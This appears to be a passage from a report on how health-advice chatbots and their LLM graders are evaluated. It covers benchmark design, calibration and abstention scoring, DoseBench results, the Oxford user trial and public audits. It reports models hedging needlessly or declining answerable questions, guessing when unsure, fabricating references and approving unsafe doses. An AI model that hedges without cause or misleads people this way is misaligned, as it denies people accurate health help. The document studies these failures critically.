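OpenAI compared its GPT-4.1 grader for HealthBench with physicians who had judged whether answers met particular criteria, and found that the grader agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. It measured agreement using macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". *LiveMedBench* (2026), which adopts the method, explains that plain accuracy can mislead when most criteria are met or most are not. If 90 of 100 criteria are met, a grader that marks them all as met is 90% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 0.47. The UKHSA grader scored 0.53 and 0.59 on factual consistency.

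Matching physicians is a modest standard if physicians often disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, usually two for each case, and finds disagreement on 22.5% of cases. The physicians judged criteria met 77% of the time, so two who marked at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases. Together, the two disagreement rates imply a kappa of roughly 0.36, lower than the UKHSA reviewers' overall 0.56.

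Physicians disagreed 25.8% of the time on the criteria for emergency referrals, which assess whether an answer sends people for urgent care when they need it. A missing sentence here can be fatal, but if two physicians can't agree whether "see a doctor soon" is urgent enough, the grader has no clear standard to match. More specific criteria could reduce the problem, because a grader can check for a named symptom more easily than it can judge whether a reply sounds urgent. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese clinical benchmark, the criteria for some questions require explicit warning signs, and a missing emergency trigger is one of the common faults in low-scoring answers.

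### Graders with one narrow task

Some clinical graders do much better, which suggests that the weak results aren't inevitable. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* describes a grader that only marks answers to patients' questions around the time of a procedure. It agreed with physicians on 93.1% of 1,285 exchanges, with a kappa of 0.85. The questions came from 112 patients at two Mayo Clinic sites and covered a much narrower range than public health questions, which include vaccines, air pollution and food poisoning.

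Clear instructions also help. *Artificial Authority*, a review of such graders in health care, reports a case in which detailed scoring guidelines cut a grader's average error from 1.20 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 3. The grader also flagged mistakes that human reviewers had missed, including an answer about asthma that named drugs that don't treat it.

The closest direct test of whether graders recognise danger comes from mental health. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* tested graders on chatbot replies to users who might be at risk of suicide. Of the 106 instances that clinicians had agreed to rate as "high potential for harm", Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 24 and GPT-5.2 missed 16. These graders were looking specifically for harm, in a field where the warning signs are fairly well known. There is no obvious reason to expect a general grader that averages six dimensions to do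 better.

### Technical vocabulary and answers people can read

The GlobalHealthAtlas rubric scores everyday language 1 out of 10 for terminology and gives flawless expert vocabulary full marks, including on "popular science" questions. That rule might suit a tool for epidemiologists, but a parent who can't follow the answer doesn't benefit from its precision and may miss a warning.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *REPQA*, mark vocabulary in the opposite direction. Their benchmark has 533 questions and answers from 27 public sources, on subjects such as smoking, diet, HIV and blood pressure, and health professionals reviewed them all. The researchers told 25 models to write at a reading level of 6 with no professional terms. They measured the level with the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which estimates the American school grade that a reader needs:

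$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

"Carbon monoxide has a substantially greater affinity for haemoglobin than oxygen, precipitating tissue hypoxia" has 14 words and 37 syllables, which puts it at a reading grade of 21. "Never run a generator in a garage, even with the door open" is at about grade 8, and most people would find it easy.

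The researchers also counted how many words appeared on a list of 2,058 medical terms. To check accuracy, they had GPT-4.1 write multiple-choice questions from the reference answers, then had GPT-4o mini answer them using each model's response. If GPT-4o mini picked the right option, the response presumably contained the necessary information.

Most models missed the target reading level, some by writing too simply. On questions asking for advice, o4-mini wrote at grade 3.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at grade 9.0. Their accuracy was 80.5% and 81.3%, so o4-mini lost very little by writing more simply.

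Training a model to write simply had a more mixed effect. Qiu and colleagues' strongest method cut medical terms by 73% on average. But after this training, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on advice was 64.8%, compared with 73.0% when it was only told to write simply. In one answer about cholesterol drugs, the trained model kept statins but dropped the names of several other types. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, was more accurate on all four kinds of question after the training than with the instruction alone.

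A readability score does not show whether an answer is dangerous. The dangerous instruction "Run the generator in the garage with the door open" has ten words and 15 syllables, which puts it at grade 6.0, exactly the target. The multiple-choice check would catch the mistake only if one of its questions were about garages. A benchmark for public advice should measure readability separately, and should not let readability or technical vocabulary make up for a dangerous error.

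### Planting dangerous errors

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested whether graders recognise danger by planting errors in the work of AI agents that operate in patients' records. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error, such as a skipped blood test or a dose ten times too high. Preset rules assigned each error to one of four levels of potential harm, though no clinician reviewed the levels. Six open models then judged the correct and faulty versions separately.

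None of the 12 most severe errors changed the agent's final answer, so judges who saw only that answer could not have detected them. They still flagged 89% of these errors, but only because they flagged answers readily, including 56% of the correct runs. Once the judges could also see what the agent had done and what the records system had returned, they flagged 97% of the severe errors and only 7% of the correct runs. A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, and a grader of public health answers will probably need to see the relevant guidance.

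Ghafouri also cites work by Fox and others in which graders of clinical notes detected added or altered content but did little better than chance at detecting omissions. This is worrying for advice to the public, because most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions.

A public health version could start with several hundred free-form answers that experts have approved. Researchers would make altered copies of each one, for example:

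| Planted change | The generator answer |
|---|---|
| None that matters | "Petrol" becomes "gasoline" |
| Mild error | Test the alarm once a year instead of once a month |
| Severe error | A garage is safe with the door open |
| Severe omission | No mention of garages or open windows |

Several experts would rate the severity of each change, and the researchers would report the detection rate for each severity level alongside the false alarms on the unchanged answers. The researchers should write every severe error in both technical and plain language. If a grader catches 95% of the plain versions but only 70% of the technical ones, technical wording makes severe errors harder for it to detect.

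The number of severe errors in the test matters most. A grader that caught all 12 of Ghafouri's severe errors could still miss up to about one in five in the long run, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it caught all 300 in a larger test, that limit would be about 1%. The test should also include dangerous answers that models have produced on their own, because planted errors may stand out from the surrounding text more than those mistakes do.

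## When should a model decline or express doubt?

Even a perfect grader has to decide how to score "I don't know". If it scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, a model loses nothing by guessing, but if it scores too high, a model can do well without helping anybody. The choice reflects a disagreement about whether hedging (adding doubt to an answer) and abstention (declining, or saying that the evidence doesn't settle the question) make health advice safer or only less useful.

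### Calibration and the price of an error

A model can decide sensibly when to decline only if it can judge how likely it is to be right. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, about 80 are right. A model that gets only 60 right is overconfident, and one that gets 95 right is underconfident.

Good calibration isn't enough. A model that gets 80% of questions right and labels every answer "80% sure" is perfectly calibrated, but readers can't tell which answers to doubt.

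Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for declining, and takes away *k* points for an error. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

$$p - k(1-p)$$

Declining earns nothing, so the model should answer only when this is above zero, which means

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 4, a model should answer only when it is more than 80% confident. At exactly 80%, it can expect to earn 4 points from four right answers in five and lose 4 on the wrong one. The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point and 90% for a penalty of 9.

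Ordinary accuracy scoring sets *k*, the penalty for a wrong answer, to zero, so the confidence threshold for answering is also zero and a guess is always worth making. On 100 PubHealthBench questions where a model can do no better than chance, guessing among the seven options earns about 14 points, while declining earns none. With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, the same guesses would score about −72.

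*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests state the required confidence in their instructions. For example, the instruction might be to answer only if more than 90% sure, because an error loses nine points. A model can then adjust when it answers to suit the stakes, and testers can check whether it does.

The harm a wrong answer could do varies from one public health question to another. If the NOHARM weights for mild, moderate and severe harm (1, 8 and 24) were used as penalties for wrong answers, a model would need to be 50%, 89% or 96% sure before answering. It could answer a question about how often to test a carbon monoxide alarm with some doubt, but it would have to be almost certain before telling a family where to run a generator.

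### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, measures guessing with a set of difficult factual questions (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The models have no search tools, and their instructions say to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than a wrong answer. The firm then takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and reports the share it answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all.

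This is a test of general knowledge, not a health test. Health is only one of its six subject areas, and these figures cover all six:

| Model | Published | Wrong answers, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 55% |
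| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 59% |

The October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November figures from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The firm attributes all these wrong answers to a tendency to guess, though a model may have been sure of some of them.

Developers can evidently change this behaviour without making a model less accurate. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose slightly.

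A model that can answer more questions correctly has fewer chances to guess, so its rate of guessing when it lacks an answer doesn't alone show how many wrong answers people would get. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current table in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It answered 79% of questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it answered about 12% incorrectly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% correctly and between 4% and 5% incorrectly.

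Which model scores higher depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, which the firm uses, Fable scores 67 and Carbon 54. With a penalty of 4, Fable would score about 31 and Carbon about 40. Carbon overtakes Fable at a penalty of just under 3. Fable might do better if its instructions stated the higher penalty, because it could decline more often. But an agency that considers a wrong answer four times as bad as a right answer is good shouldn't choose a model by the published ranking.

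Even with a low penalty, a test can reward models for declining too often. A model that declined every question in the 2025 test would have scored 0 and placed fourth among 36 models, because only three scored above zero.

### Missing information in questions about painkillers

*Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest detailed evidence on health questions. Its benchmark, DoseBench, has 230 questions about whether an adult may take a particular dose of paracetamol or ibuprofen. These are personal questions rather than public health ones, but the answers depend on published rules that are the same for most adults, so the task resembles applying official guidance to one person's situation.

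Most of the questions came from Reddit, and most of the others from existing medical question sets. Two annotators independently labelled each one using the American product labels, and agreed on 222 of the 230:

- "Yes" (74 questions) means the rules allow the dose.
- "No" (114 questions) means the dose breaks a rule under every reasonable reading.
- "Ambiguous" (42 questions) means that a missing detail could change the answer, or that the question needs clinical judgement.

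One ambiguous question was whether someone could take another 500 mg of paracetamol after the first 500 mg hadn't worked well enough. The person didn't say when they took the first dose, so nobody can check the interval between doses.

Eight models answered each question five times, and the researchers counted the most common answer. The instructions explicitly told the models to choose "ambiguous" when information was incomplete. In further rounds, the researchers added a checklist (check the strength, earlier doses, times and missing information), a sheet of facts from the drug labels, or both. These are the results for the two newest models:

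| Model | Added to the question | Right overall | Forbidden doses approved | Ambiguous questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | Nothing | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |
| | Checklist | 42.6% | 5.3% | 95.2% |
| | Drug facts | 67.0% | 14.9% | 66.7% |
| | Both | 62.2% | 12.3% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Nothing | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% |
| | Checklist | 30.9% | 0.0% | 95.2% |
| | Drug facts | 65.7% | 28.9% | 33.3% |
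| | Both | 60.4% | 14.9% | 71.4% |

Older models were worse at noticing gaps. GPT-4o-mini recognised under 10% of the ambiguous questions and approved 48% of the forbidden doses. It told one person that taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day was within safe limits, because it checked only the daily total and not the 1,000 mg limit for a single dose.

The effect of adding drug facts to the prompt matters most for people who want to tie answers to official text. With the fact sheet, all eight models became more accurate, but six became worse at recognising when information was missing. GPT-5.4-mini recognised two-thirds of the ambiguous questions without the sheet and one-third with it. A likely reason is that models tend to apply a rule when it is in the prompt. If the sheet includes "every 6 hours", the model may answer as if six hours have passed.

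The models were also badly calibrated. They rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and GPT-5.6-terra averaged 9.2 when it was right and 8.6 when it was wrong. Overall it was about 90% confident and 55% accurate. The penalty rule would help little with such a model, because many of its wrong answers would pass an 80% threshold. For the five models with downloadable weights, the researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer, but this was no better a guide to whether the answer was right.

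The results probably understate what the best chatbots can do, because five of the eight models are small or medium-sized open ones and the two newest ran with reasoning switched off. Only 42 questions were ambiguous, so a single answer changes the last column by over two points. The side effect of supplying the rules is still worth checking for in any retrieval system, however good the model.

### Questions that the guidance doesn't answer

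PubHealthBench can't test whether a model declines when it should, because its documents contain the answer to every question, so declining is always a mistake. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that a safe system should admit uncertainty when its documents don't contain the answer, and they call for tests of this.

Tests that include unanswerable questions would also need different marking criteria. Under the current criteria, a model that correctly answered "the guidance doesn't cover this" would pass on faithfulness but probably fail on completeness. Each unanswerable question needs a reference answer that states what information is missing.

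Researchers could make many such questions cheaply:

- **Delete the source passage.** If the researchers remove the PubHealthBench passage on scabies surveillance, the search will return something similar, perhaps the watch period for another infection, and the model has to notice that it doesn't apply. A reviewer would have to confirm that no other passage contains the answer.
- **Remove a detail about the person asking.** *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) uses this approach with medical exam questions, removing context and adding an option to abstain. A public health version could leave out the country or the person's age.
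- **Ask about something unknown.** An example is how many people a flu strain that hasn't yet appeared will put in hospital next winter.
- **Build in a false premise.** Someone might ask how many weeks a person with tetanus must isolate. Tetanus doesn't spread from person to person, so no number is right.

Models often correct faulty questions or fill in incomplete ones without mentioning the problem. When *Abstain-R1* (2026) tested ordinary models on whether an apple tree gives bananas or oranges, they answered "apple". In its medical example, ordinary models often added details that weren't in the question and gave one diagnosis, while a model trained to abstain answered that the evidence was insufficient.

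When a test deletes a passage, the right answer depends on whether the model may draw on its training. Suppose the collection no longer contains the advice on measles and school, but the model learned the four-day rule in training. For an agency's own tool, the right answer is "I can't find this in our guidance". That would be unhelpful from a general chatbot, which should answer "four days" and note that it hasn't checked the current advice. The test's instructions need to specify which kind of service the model is providing.

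Graders also need a definition of abstention. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) defines it to include "I don't know", other expressions of high uncertainty, and replies that point out a fault in the question. It excludes direct answers without enough caveats. This definition works for questions with no answer, but it could reward a model that always answers and adds a string of caveats. For a question about tetanus that rests on a false premise, the grader should require the reply to correct the premise.

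Tests should pair every unanswerable question with an answerable one, since a model that declines everything would otherwise get full marks. They should also report separately how often a model answers questions it should decline and how often it declines questions it should answer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 real questions are unanswerable, and a model correctly declines 90% of those but also declines 10% of the answerable ones. It declines 45 questions that it should and 95 that it shouldn't, so about two-thirds of its refusals are needless.

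### What the doubt is about

"I'm not sure" can mean that nobody knows, that the model needs to know more about the person, or that the model lacks a fact which somebody else has. A good answer makes clear which, because the reader should do something different in each case:

| Source of doubt | Question | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence | Will air filters in classrooms cut winter absences? | "They may, but nobody knows by how much. Filters remove virus particles from the air, but few trials have counted infections or days off school. Opening windows is cheaper and also helps." |
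| The asker's circumstances | Do I need a yellow fever vaccine for my trip? | "Which countries are you visiting, and where do you change planes? Some countries want a certificate even from people who only passed through a place with yellow fever. The certificate becomes valid ten days after the injection, so check soon." |
| The model's own ignorance | Is there a boil-water notice in my town today? | "I can't see today's notices. Your water company's website will have them. If you think there is a problem, use bottled water until you've checked, because boiling kills germs but doesn't remove chemicals." |

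More research could settle the head teacher's question about filters, but more details from the head teacher would not. The traveller can settle the second question in one reply. A model that can search might answer the third by itself. Kousar and colleagues tested only whether models recognise that information is missing. They suggest that later work should study whether models ask useful follow-up questions.

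A model can mislead people if it presents a gap in its own knowledge as disagreement among experts. For example, if it lacks reliable information on how long a child with measles should stay off school, it might answer that "advice varies". A parent may then conclude that any number of days will do.

An answer can also be useful when only part of it is certain. The reply about yellow fever leaves the main question open but gives the traveller a deadline that applies wherever they are going, which a bare refusal would have left out.

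### When caution does harm

The penalty rule gives declining a value of zero, as if nothing happens to people who get no answer. During an outbreak, many of them will ask someone else. Suppose that the next source is right with probability *q*. If people believe both sources equally and the errors are equally harmful, sending them there is worth *q* − *k*(1 − *q*). The model should then answer whenever

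$$p - k(1-p) > q - k(1-q)$$

which simplifies to *p* > *q*. The size of the penalty no longer matters, because an error costs the same wherever people hear it. The model should answer if it is more likely to be right than the source people would turn to.

For example, a model might be 75% sure how a new infection spreads. With a penalty of 4, it should decline under the simple rule. But suppose half of the people it turns away read the health agency's page, which is right 99% of the time, and the other half ask a social media group that is right 40% of the time. They get the right answer about 70% of the time, so the refusal makes them slightly worse off. If 90% of them would go to the agency's page, they would be right 93% of the time, and the model should send them there.

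These numbers are invented, and a company rarely knows where people go after a refusal. A model can often avoid the choice by giving its best answer, an estimate of how likely that answer is to be correct, and a link to the agency's page. Declining altogether makes most sense when a much better source is easy to reach, such as an emergency line for someone who has swallowed poison.

Some people who get no answer will do nothing, which can also be dangerous, as it was in many of NOHARM's clinical cases.

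DoseBench gives some idea of how often models hedge needlessly. Without any added text, GPT-5.6-terra correctly rejected 55 of the 114 forbidden doses and approved 17. It gave no clear answer on nearly all of the other 42, although the rules plainly forbade them. Someone who asks about an unsafe dose of paracetamol needs to hear "no", and "it depends" may sound like permission. Qwen2.5-14B approved the fewest forbidden doses, but it also approved only 22% of the permitted ones.

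The checklist stopped GPT-5.4-mini from approving any forbidden dose, but the model then correctly answered only 31 of the 188 answerable questions. Its overall accuracy was lower than if it had answered "yes" to every question.

DoseBench doesn't cover vaccines or outbreaks, where needless hedging may be more or less common. IatroBench's few scenarios on harm reduction suggest that needless hedging may be worse on sensitive subjects.

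Needless doubt can also misstate the science. Smoking causes lung cancer, and two doses of measles vaccine protect about 97% of people. An answer that smoking "may be linked" to cancer, or that "experts have different views" on whether the vaccine works, presents a settled question as an open one. This is called false balance, and it is a calibration error, just as overconfidence is. If a model writes "the evidence is mixed" about 100 claims and 99 of them are well established, its wording is far too weak. A test of abstention should therefore include settled questions and count hedging on them as an error.

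Expressing doubt helps readers only if the model does it selectively. Suppose 10 of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong. If all 100 end with "consult a health professional", readers can't use the phrase to decide which answers to check. If the chatbot instead puts a specific warning on 20 answers, including 8 of the wrong ones, 40% of the answers with a warning are wrong, compared with 2.5% of the rest.

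## Do test scores predict what happens when people ask?

All three views rely on tests in which researchers write the questions and score the replies. Outside a test, people have to decide what to ask, mention the details that matter, understand the answer and act on it. Those who trust benchmarks expect models with higher scores to lead to better decisions. Sceptics think so much can go wrong between the question and the decision that the scores provide little evidence of harm or benefit.

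Some invented numbers illustrate the dispute. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time when a question includes everything it needs, and always wrong otherwise. If 70% of people include everything, and 60% of those who get a right answer follow it, then about 40% of all the people who ask get a right answer and follow it. Raising the model's accuracy on those complete questions to 99% would add less than two percentage points, while getting 90% of people to ask complete questions would add about 11.

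### People and models in the Oxford trial

The best evidence for the sceptics is a randomised trial at the University of Oxford, though it is a clinical study of individual symptoms and applies to public health only by analogy. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,298 adults, selected to reflect the British population, worked through scenarios that doctors had written. These included a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out with friends and a new mother who feels constantly exhausted and out of breath. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do next, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital.

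The researchers randomly gave each person one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or told them to use their usual sources, such as a search engine. They also put the scenarios directly to the models. These are the results, from Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026):

| Task | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
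| Choose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People using a model did no better than the control group on either task, a far worse result than a reader would expect from the 94.9% figure alone.

The choice of what to do matters more for safety than the name of the illness, and here the gap between models alone and people using them was much smaller, at about 12 points. One reason is that the models alone also did poorly, choosing the wrong course of action in over four cases out of ten, though they could usually name the illness. A test of diagnosis only would have missed this weakness.

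To find out what went wrong, the team read 30 of the conversations. Participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes replied with misleading or incorrect information. Bean and colleagues add that many replies mixed good and bad recommendations, which users struggled to tell apart.

The participants were acting out a written scenario, and people who are actually ill might describe their symptoms more fully or consider the reply more carefully. The three models are also old now. A newer model that asks for missing details might do better with the same people, but someone would have to repeat the trial to find out.

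Many public health questions need fewer details than these scenarios did. "How long should a child with measles stay off school?" includes almost everything a model needs except the country. "Does my daughter need another measles vaccine?" is more like the Oxford scenarios, because the answer depends on her age, where she lives and which doses she has already had. Users therefore probably lose less of the model's accuracy when they ask about general rules than when the answer depends on their own circumstances.

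### The same question in different words

In the Oxford trial, slight changes in wording produced very different answers. In the worst example, two participants described almost the same symptoms of a bleed around the brain. A model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

A benchmark that asks each question once can't detect this. Even when questions are asked in two wordings, the average score can stay the same while many individual answers change. Rewording barely changed Public-Model's score on the GlobalHealthAtlas questions, but a model could answer 860 of 1,000 questions correctly in each version even if 100 right answers turned wrong and 100 wrong ones turned right. One person in five would then get a right or wrong answer depending on how they phrased the question. Researchers should report the share of questions on which the answer changed as well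 as the two averages.

Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues (2025) propose a test of this kind in *Evaluating Safety of Large Language Models for Patient-facing Medical Question Answering*. They generated rephrasings of patients' questions and put them to eight models. Standard automatic measures of quality matched human judgements only weakly, so a developer who relied on those measures could easily miss an unsafe reply to a rephrased question.

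People also add text to their questions, such as something they have just read. *Good evidence confuses ChatGPT when used for health information* (2024), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, reports that an early version of ChatGPT got 80% of health questions right when researchers asked the question alone, but only 63% when they included evidence for or against the claim. A parent who pastes in an article about vaccines and asks "Is this true?" is adding text in much the same way. Retrieval systems also add text to a question, though text from a well-kept official collection should at least be reliable. The ChatGPT model tested is long out of date, so the size of the drop may not apply now.

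### The audit behind the "highly problematic" headlines

In an audit, researchers put questions to the chatbots the public uses, and experts grade the replies. One such audit, *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* in *BMJ Open*, was the source of the spring 2026 reports that a fifth of chatbots' health answers were "highly problematic".

In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues asked each of five chatbots 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts per subject rated the answers. They counted an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a member of the public to an ineffective treatment, or to harm if followed without professional guidance. They also looked for false balance between scientific and unscientific claims.

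Half of the questions were closed, often with one correct answer, and half were open. These are the counts, some of them worked out from the published totals:

| Type of question | Not problematic | Somewhat problematic | Highly problematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed (125 answers) | 75 (60%) | 41 (33%) | 9 (7%) |
| Open (125 answers) | 51 (41%) | 34 (27%) | 40 (32%) |
| All (250 answers) | 126 (50%) | 75 (30%) | 49 (20%) |

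Highly problematic answers were more than four times as common on open questions. This agrees with PubHealthBench, where every model did much worse without answer options. One open question was "Which supplements are best for overall health?" The wording suggests that some supplements are worth taking, and a chatbot that simply answers with a list makes the mistake of accepting that premise.

The researchers wrote questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice. They acknowledge that this may have overstated how common such answers are, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. Eickhoff (2026), in *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing*, agrees that neutral wording would probably produce fewer errors, but replies that most people don't word their health questions carefully. Some of the published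 examples, such as "Are hepatitis B vaccines effective?", are already neutral. The audit is good evidence that these chatbots could fail on ordinary-sounding questions, but the 20% figure does not estimate how often they fail the public.

The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition, though about a quarter of their answers on vaccines and cancer were still problematic. Eickhoff suggests that vaccines and cancer have large, well-organised bodies of research, while online advice about diet and sport is full of contradictions. An agency might therefore find a chatbot more reliable on vaccines than on diet, where people may feel less need to check its answers.

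The five chatbots did not differ significantly overall. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that 29 of 50 answers from Grok, xAI's chatbot, were highly problematic. That is almost certainly the count of all Grok's problematic answers, as Eickhoff reports, because the five chatbots together gave only 49 highly problematic ones. With 50 questions, Grok's 58% has a margin of error of about 14 points.

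The choice of models is a bigger limitation. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists them as ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. OpenAI had already replaced GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT by the summer of 2024, so the first label may be wrong. The audit included no paid versions and no models released after February 2025. Newspapers reported it more than a year after that.

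### Audits with plainer questions and newer models

Chatbots can also give bad answers to questions that weren't designed to trick them. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* summarises an audit by Draelos and others of four chatbots' replies to patients seeking medical advice. Problematic replies ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, and unsafe replies from 5% for Claude to 13% for GPT-4o and Llama. The questions were again clinical, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

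The *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* tested newer models on questions about rosacea, a skin condition, and found that they still invented references. Depending on the set of questions, ChatGPT-5.2 fabricated 18% to 50% of its references and DeepSeek-V3.2 fabricated 10% to 58%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. In Tiller's earlier audit, no chatbot produced a fully accurate reference list in 25 attempts, so this fault has lasted through several generations of models. It matters for public advice because readers tend to take a list of references as proof.

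The newer audits come closest to public health on the subject of diet. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* covers 290 answers from five chatbots to 58 questions about vegetarian and vegan eating. All five gave some potentially harmful content, and the differences in safety between them could have been due to chance. The researchers note that people see this subject as low risk, although some groups need supplements or extra care. A general reply about plant protein may be fine for most adults but leave out the vitamin B12 that a pregnant vegan needs.

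People may also ask chatbots for false health claims on purpose. In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Modi, Alex and colleagues made 90 such requests to each of six platforms in November 2025. ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) and Claude (Sonnet 4.5) produced no disinformation, while Grok, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI produced it in 60% to 73% of cases. Copilot did worse than in a similar test in 2023, so newer versions aren't always safer.

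### Links to stem-cell clinics

Researchers at Simon Fraser University in Canada studied the links that chatbots give in answer to common questions about stem cells and Alzheimer's disease, autism or cerebral palsy, such as "Are stem cells good for autism?" Many clinics sell unproven stem-cell treatments for these conditions. The team ran 540 queries on six chatbots from London, Montreal, New York, Paris and Toronto, and collected 5,025 links.

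Nearly a quarter of the links (23.4%) led to businesses that sell treatments, according to Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026). Only 3.7% led to governments and other public institutions, so sellers outnumbered them by six to one. Research institutions supplied about half of the links. The chatbots differed enormously:

| Chatbot | Links to businesses selling treatments |
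|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

The questions weren't written to mislead, although "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" is a hopeful way to ask. The university published these results in November 2026 and named the chatbots but not their versions, so the results may not cover the newest models.

A chatbot could cite a clinic's page while explaining that the treatment is unproven, so a link to a clinic doesn't by itself mean the advice was bad. But the reader is still one click from a sales page, and Jeremy Snyder, who led the study, says the chatbots present information as "a sort of ground truth" with a link that appears reputable.

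About 17% of the commercial links led to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that has nothing to do with stem cells and that the researchers had not asked about. The researchers believe these clinics published pages on stem cells purely to appear in related searches.

This is one reason to tie answers to official guidance. A chatbot that searches only an agency's documents can't retrieve a clinic's advertisement, but one that searches the open web has to judge which sources to trust. PubHealthBench can't measure that judgement because its collection contains only government guidance. An agency could add a few hundred sales pages to the collection and count how often each model relies on them.

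The Canadian results are also a reason not to choose a chatbot by one audit. Grok had the fewest commercial links in them but the most problematic answers in Tiller's audit, though not by a significant margin.

### The man who replaced salt with bromide

Audits find answers that could cause harm, but they don't follow people who act on them. In 2025, doctors in the United States described one such person, a 60-year-old man, in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*. He had read about the harms of table salt and wanted to cut chloride from his diet entirely. After reading on ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride, he ate sodium bromide instead of salt for three months (Illingworth, 2026, *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*).

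He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating, and he spent three weeks in hospital. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so nobody else knows exactly what he asked, which version he used or whether the reply included a warning. When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a note that the context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

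Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so a chemistry benchmark might have marked that reply correct. The danger came from eating it, a purpose the man may or may not have mentioned. He had studied nutrition at college and saw the diet as an experiment on himself, so he might have tried something similar after reading a website.

In 2026, Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots. None made the same mistake, but he thought their answers left too much out. The poisoning shows that a plausible answer without a warning can end in serious injury, though one case can't show how often this happens. NOHARM counts this kind of omission as harm.

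### Chatbots compared with search engines

A chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time may still be an improvement if people would otherwise read something worse. In April 2025, 71% of Americans used search engines to answer health questions, according to Columbia University's *Paging ‘Dr. ChatGPT’*, so it is fair to compare chatbots with search results.

In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Marcos Fernández-Pichel and colleagues at the University of Santiago de Compostela put 150 health questions to four search engines and seven language models. The search engines answered 50% to 70% correctly, and the models about 80%. The search engines' main problem was that many of the pages they returned didn't answer the question.

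Fernández-Pichel told Finnegan (2025), in *Vaccine information*, that the models' answers were often more focused, and he praised GPT-4's clear reply that no credible evidence links vaccines to autism. He also said that 10% to 15% of the models' responses were inaccurate, a rate he considers too high for health information. Live search results helped the smaller, free models match or beat the best systems, which supports retrieval, at least when the search finds good pages.

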